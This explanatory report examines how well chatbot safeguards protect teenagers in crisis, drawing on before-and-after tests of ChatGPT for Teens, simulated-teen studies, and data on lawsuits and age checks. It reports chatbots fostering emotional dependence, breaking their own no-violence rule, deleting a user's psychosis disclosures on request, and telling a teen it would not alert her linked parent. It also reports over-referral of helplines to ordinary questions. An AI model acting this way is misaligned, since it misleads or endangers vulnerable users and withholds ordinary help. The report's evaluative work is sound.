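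Face scans also make errors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2024 that the best software it tested misjudged age by about three years on average. That is accurate enough to tell a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old, but not a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. A company can keep out more minors by requiring users to look well over 18, but more young adults will then have to show an identity document.

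Parental controls also work only if parents use them. The Youth AI Safety Institute says in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that such controls do not help most families, because people do not understand or adopt them. In January 2024, Snap's chief executive told the US Senate that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Parents may be even less likely to look for controls on a chatbot, because many do not know their children use one. *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), a Common Sense Media executive's evidence to the Senate, reports that about seven in ten teenagers said they used AI chatbots, but only 37% of their parents knew.

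These gaps combine to reduce the share of teenagers whom parental alerts can protect. Suppose a company correctly identifies 88% of its teenage users as teenagers, 10% of those have linked a parent's account, and an alert reaches the parent in 80% of real crises. The alerts would cover 0.88 × 0.10 × 0.80, or about 7%, of teenagers in crisis. Doubling the share of linked accounts would help far more than perfecting the detection software.

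### Early tests of ChatGPT's answers

In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) sent GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5, the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52, according to Patient Safety Learning. *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* (Quinn) reports that GPT-5 was also more likely to continue a risky conversation. CCDH blamed safe completion, in which the model tries to give a safe partial answer instead of refusing (MLex, *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says*, 2025).

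If the two sets of answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 11 answers about 15% of the time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse, but it does not support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was safer. CCDH also counted only harmful answers, so a chatbot that refused every request, including those from people who needed help, would have had a perfect score.

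A month later, Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford psychiatrists published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots had become better at answering explicit statements about suicide, but they often failed to recognise other mental-health conditions. Their answers were usually appropriate in brief exchanges, which Common Sense Media took as a sign that companies had worked on the standard scenarios. The answers became much worse in longer conversations. Meta told Education Week (2025) that the tests predated important updates. Companies can nearly always make this objection because they change their chatbots faster than outsiders can publish. Outsiders can answer it only by repeating their tests.

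### ChatGPT before and after its teenage mode

The Youth AI Safety Institute was able to run such a test when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. It had already run a large set of prompts on teenage accounts in July and early August 2026, and ran the same prompts again from 25 August. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis or medical resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts on a 13-year-old's account.

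| The answer included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| At least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

The three-point fall in the share of answers offering any resource could easily be due to chance. The fall in the share naming a hotline probably is not, and the change varied greatly by subject. The hotline share fell from 63% to 3% for depression, from 64% to 32% for psychosis, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but it rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. No answer about eating disorders named a hotline in either period, though the share offering some resource rose from 78% to 83%.

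Suggesting hotlines less often does not always make answers worse, since a teenager with low mood may need a parent or doctor more than a crisis line. The institute's clinicians judged much of the new advice sound, and some of it better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie target and told her to see a doctor about dangerous symptoms. It also refused all sexual role-play, as it had before the launch.

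The loss of questions is harder to defend. A question such as "Are you safe right now?" can reveal that somebody needs help within minutes. After the launch, ChatGPT asked nothing when a tester wrote that a friend had said goodbye and stopped answering. Its messages were about half as long as before but harder to read, with the reading level rising from eighth to tenth grade in the matched tests.

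ChatGPT failed in tests involving delusion and violence. A tester said they had gone three days without sleep, heard voices and received secret messages, then claimed to be joking. ChatGPT agreed to remove these statements from its memory, although it also recommended talking to an adult. In other chats it said it would not role-play violence, then did. OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid first-person violent role-play. However, these prompts were fiction, so they show little about whether OpenAI would notice a user planning an attack.

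The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) cannot show whether the teenage mode caused any of these differences, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. The institute did not measure how often its reviewers agreed. It says that it takes money from companies whose products it tests, but that those companies have no control over the results. Even so, the assessment is the best before-and-after evidence on a major safeguard, and it shows no clear improvement in how ChatGPT answers teenagers in crisis.

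### What happens when a teenager pushes back

A larger study, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), isolated the effect of one safeguard. It used a language model to play teenagers in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, based on 106 situations written by clinicians. It ran every situation twice, once without special instructions for the chatbot and once with a system instruction based on OpenAI's principles for under-18s. That instruction said the user was 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to put safety first, discourage dependence and encourage support from trusted people.

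| Type of failure | No instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 safety criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

All 18 chatbots improved, very probably because of the instruction, since nothing else differed between the two versions. The instruction worked best on behaviour it explicitly discouraged. It did not improve responses to a teenager who hinted at suicide, and many of the improved answers on dependence only partly met the clinicians' standard.

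The percentages overstate how often a single conversation goes wrong, because Mock and colleagues varied how the teenager behaved in each situation and counted the situation as a failure if the chatbot failed in any variation. Without the instruction, failure rates in matched conversations were about 20% when the teenager accepted outside help and 24% when the teenager declined it. Failures on diagnosis and substance misuse rose by about 12 percentage points when the teenager argued with the chatbot's refusal.

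The instruction's success on dependence seems to conflict with the institute's results. The institute sent ChatGPT 168 prompts about friendship and feelings before and after the launch, and the answers hardly changed. In both periods, ChatGPT told a tester whose friends worried about her use, "You don't have to stop talking to me." A likely explanation is that OpenAI already gave teenage accounts special treatment before August, so the institute was comparing two versions of a protected account.

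*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examined whether chatbots keep recommending help after a user refuses it. The study used 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. In each, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused help up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of cases they did so in the first reply. They differed widely in how long they continued. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help after one refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash kept going through almost all ten.

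Newer versions were less persistent in all five pairs that the researchers compared, and persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. This is a reason not to assume that each new model is safer, but repeating a helpline number is not obviously the best response to someone who has refused it. The Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe, which Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely did once the user changed the subject. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it, a question volunteers learn to ask in suicide-prevention training.

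Both studies tested models through the interfaces that software developers use, without the extra filters of a consumer app, and used language models to score most of the answers. *SAFE-Teen* found only moderate agreement between its scoring model and clinicians on whether a chatbot had failed.

### Sued and unsued companies

If lawsuits make chatbots safer, the companies that families and states have sued should improve more than the others, but no published study appears to have tested this. The closest evidence comes from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research group FAR.AI. It tested the public versions of six products in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played six people with suicidal thoughts or plans, two of them teenagers.

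| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours | Main legal pressure by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, three characters | 85% to 92.5% | Death suits since 2024; state suits |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | Regulators in many countries, over images |
| Replika | 76.7% | Italian orders and fine |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | A suit over a user's suicide |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | Many death suits since August 2025 |
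| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | Letter from 42 attorneys general |

Character Technologies and OpenAI, the companies that faced the most lawsuits over deaths, are near opposite ends of the table. The type of product seems to matter more than the amount of litigation. Companion apps offered crisis referrals in 5.4% of cases, compared with 82.9% for general chatbots. Companion apps also became more harmful when the user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan. Grok usually recognised the crisis but gave harmful replies anyway.

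The table does not show that the suits against Character.AI failed. Nobody ran this test in 2024, and Character.AI's replies may have been even worse then. The company also responded mainly by keeping minors out of open-ended chat rather than by improving what characters say to adults. OpenAI made the scoring model, which may have favoured GPT-5.5. A proper study would give the same prompts to chatbots from sued and unsued companies before and after a suit and compare the changes. Researchers could partly do this now with older models that are still available. The result would probably understate the effect of lawsuits, because unsued companies also read the complaints and may change their practices in response.

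No one appears to have published an audit of compliance with SB 243, California's companion chatbot law. A July 2025 version of the bill required regular independent audits with public summaries, according to a California Legislature analysis. It also required companies to count the conversations in which they detected suicidal thoughts. By September, the bill required them to report the number of crisis referrals instead, according to a later legislative analysis. With both numbers, the public could have worked out how often a detected crisis led to a referral.

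Nepal and colleagues' results suggest that the major models would easily pass a test of whether they refer users to a crisis service. The companion apps in the Singapore tests might not, but the simulated users were Singaporean, so those results do not show a breach of Californian law. *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, an article in a medical journal, criticises current rules for not requiring evidence that a chatbot can reliably recognise warning signs and respond well. A company can satisfy a referral rule with its chatbot's first reply even if the later replies are poor.

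### Where teenagers went after Character.AI's ban

How well a ban on minors protects them depends on how many move to other apps and how harmful those apps are. If a share *m* of the barred teenagers move to an app that causes *k* times as much harm per user, the ban reduces total harm among them only if *m* × *k* is less than 1. If half move to an app that is three times as harmful, total harm rises by 50%. If half move to a general chatbot that is a third as harmful, roughly the difference in harmful behaviours that Liao and colleagues found, total harm falls by more than 80%.

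No one appears to have measured either number for Character.AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that developers have launched dozens of home-made companion platforms since larger companies came under pressure to tighten their safeguards. The founder of one platform, Seewa AI, could read every conversation, although the site told users their chats were encrypted. Less guarded alternatives therefore exist, but that isn't evidence that teenagers left Character.AI for them.

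The growth in companion apps is also poor evidence of displacement, because most of it happened before the ban. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) cite a count of 16 active apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025, four months before the ban took effect. A teenager who wanted a replacement would therefore have had many options. The researchers examined five popular apps, including Replika and Nomi, and found manipulative design in all of them.

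Surveys do not yet show whether companion use has risen or fallen, because their questions differ. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers that Rauh and colleagues cite, 72% had used an AI companion and 52% did so regularly. In 2026, 67% of American children aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, and three in ten teenagers used AI daily, according to Child Magazines' *How do teens really use AI companions?*. A survey of what former Character.AI users did after leaving would be inexpensive and much more useful.

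### Why deaths cannot show whether safeguards work

The lawsuits are about deaths, so it is natural to ask whether deaths have fallen. National statistics cannot answer this, because suicide is rare and any effect of chatbots would be a small part of the total. If *N* people die in the period before a change, the smallest proportional fall that a simple before-and-after comparison would reliably detect is about:

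r = 2.8 × √(2/N)

The factor 2.8 comes from the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose 10 million American teenagers use a chatbot and 6 in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, roughly the real rate for their age. That would be 600 deaths a year, and the smallest detectable fall would be about 16%, or nearly 100 deaths.

Suppose that the chatbot contributed to 1% of those deaths and that new safeguards prevented every one of them. Six fewer people would die each year, but the difference between one year and the next varies by about 35 through chance alone. Detecting a 1% fall would take about 157,000 deaths in each period, which is more than three times the annual number of suicides among Americans of all ages. This would require about 260 years of data before the change and 260 years after it.

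It is hard to tell from suicide rates whether chatbots have become safer, because those rates also change with drug use, access to care and much else. Death records do not normally include whether someone used a chatbot. Comparing users with non-users does not solve the problem, because lonely or distressed people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. The number of lawsuits is also an unreliable measure, because it can rise as lawyers and families hear of earlier cases, even while the product is getting safer.

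Researchers could learn more from outcomes that are more common. About one in five American high-school students said in a 2023 federal survey that they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. A study would need about 25,000 teenagers in each of two groups to detect a fall from 20% to 19%, which is large but feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens gradually, so some teenagers got the new features before others. In a gradual release, the company could also create a fair comparison group by choosing at random who gets the features first. If it asked both groups about their wellbeing, it could estimate the effect without delaying a safeguard longer than it already does. An outside body would need to approve the study and see all the findings, because a company facing dozens of lawsuits has a strong reason not to publish unfavorable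 results.

### What the safeguards cost users

Safeguards can make a chatbot less useful to people who are in no danger. The Youth AI Safety Institute's clinicians thought that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder called for a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's answers included one. Some excess is reasonable, because an unneeded helpline number is easy to skip and a missed crisis may be irreversible. But someone who sees the number in every answer may stop noticing it. Tests should count needless referrals and refusals as well as harmful answers, or companies will have a reason to make their chatbots cautious about everything.

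Isolated people may also lose support they value. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot said it had temporarily halted their suicidal thoughts. Among a million users, that would be 30,000 people. The figure is self-reported and has no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot or how many people the chatbot made worse. Still, this finding and the distress among Replika's users in 2023 are reasons to be careful about sudden withdrawals.

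Teenagers reacted to Character.AI's ban with grief and sometimes relief. One wrote, "I cried over it for days", according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. Another was angry but hoped that "my addiction might be over finally", Dataconomy reported. Researchers who studied young users say that the ban ended creative and playful uses as well as risky ones (The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026)). Character.AI kept its story tools for minors, which partly answers this objection. Two AI therapy apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores without giving users notice or a referral to other care, according to Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*.

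Identity checks also expose adults to the risk that their documents will be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users. Discord had collected the photos through an outside company to settle disputes about users' ages. Most adults can avoid an identity check if a company uses age prediction, but those misclassified as minors cannot. Deleting documents quickly limits the damage from a breach.

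User protection conflicts most with privacy, because to detect a crisis a company must scan private conversations with software and sometimes have staff read them. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines companies' policies on reporting users in terms of contextual integrity, the idea that a disclosure should fit the expectations under which someone shared the information. A user who asks ChatGPT for comfort probably does not expect a stranger to read the message, especially not a police officer.

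One reply is that people accept similar limits on confidentiality elsewhere. A school counsellor keeps most confidences but will act if a pupil's life is in danger, and says so at the start. But Mock and colleagues cite research in which adolescents often feared that telling a professional about self-harm would lead to a call to their parents. Some will therefore say less to a chatbot that can alert a parent.

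Accurate information about the limits would at least let users decide what to disclose. In one of the institute's tests, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, although her account was linked to a parent's and the alerts were on.
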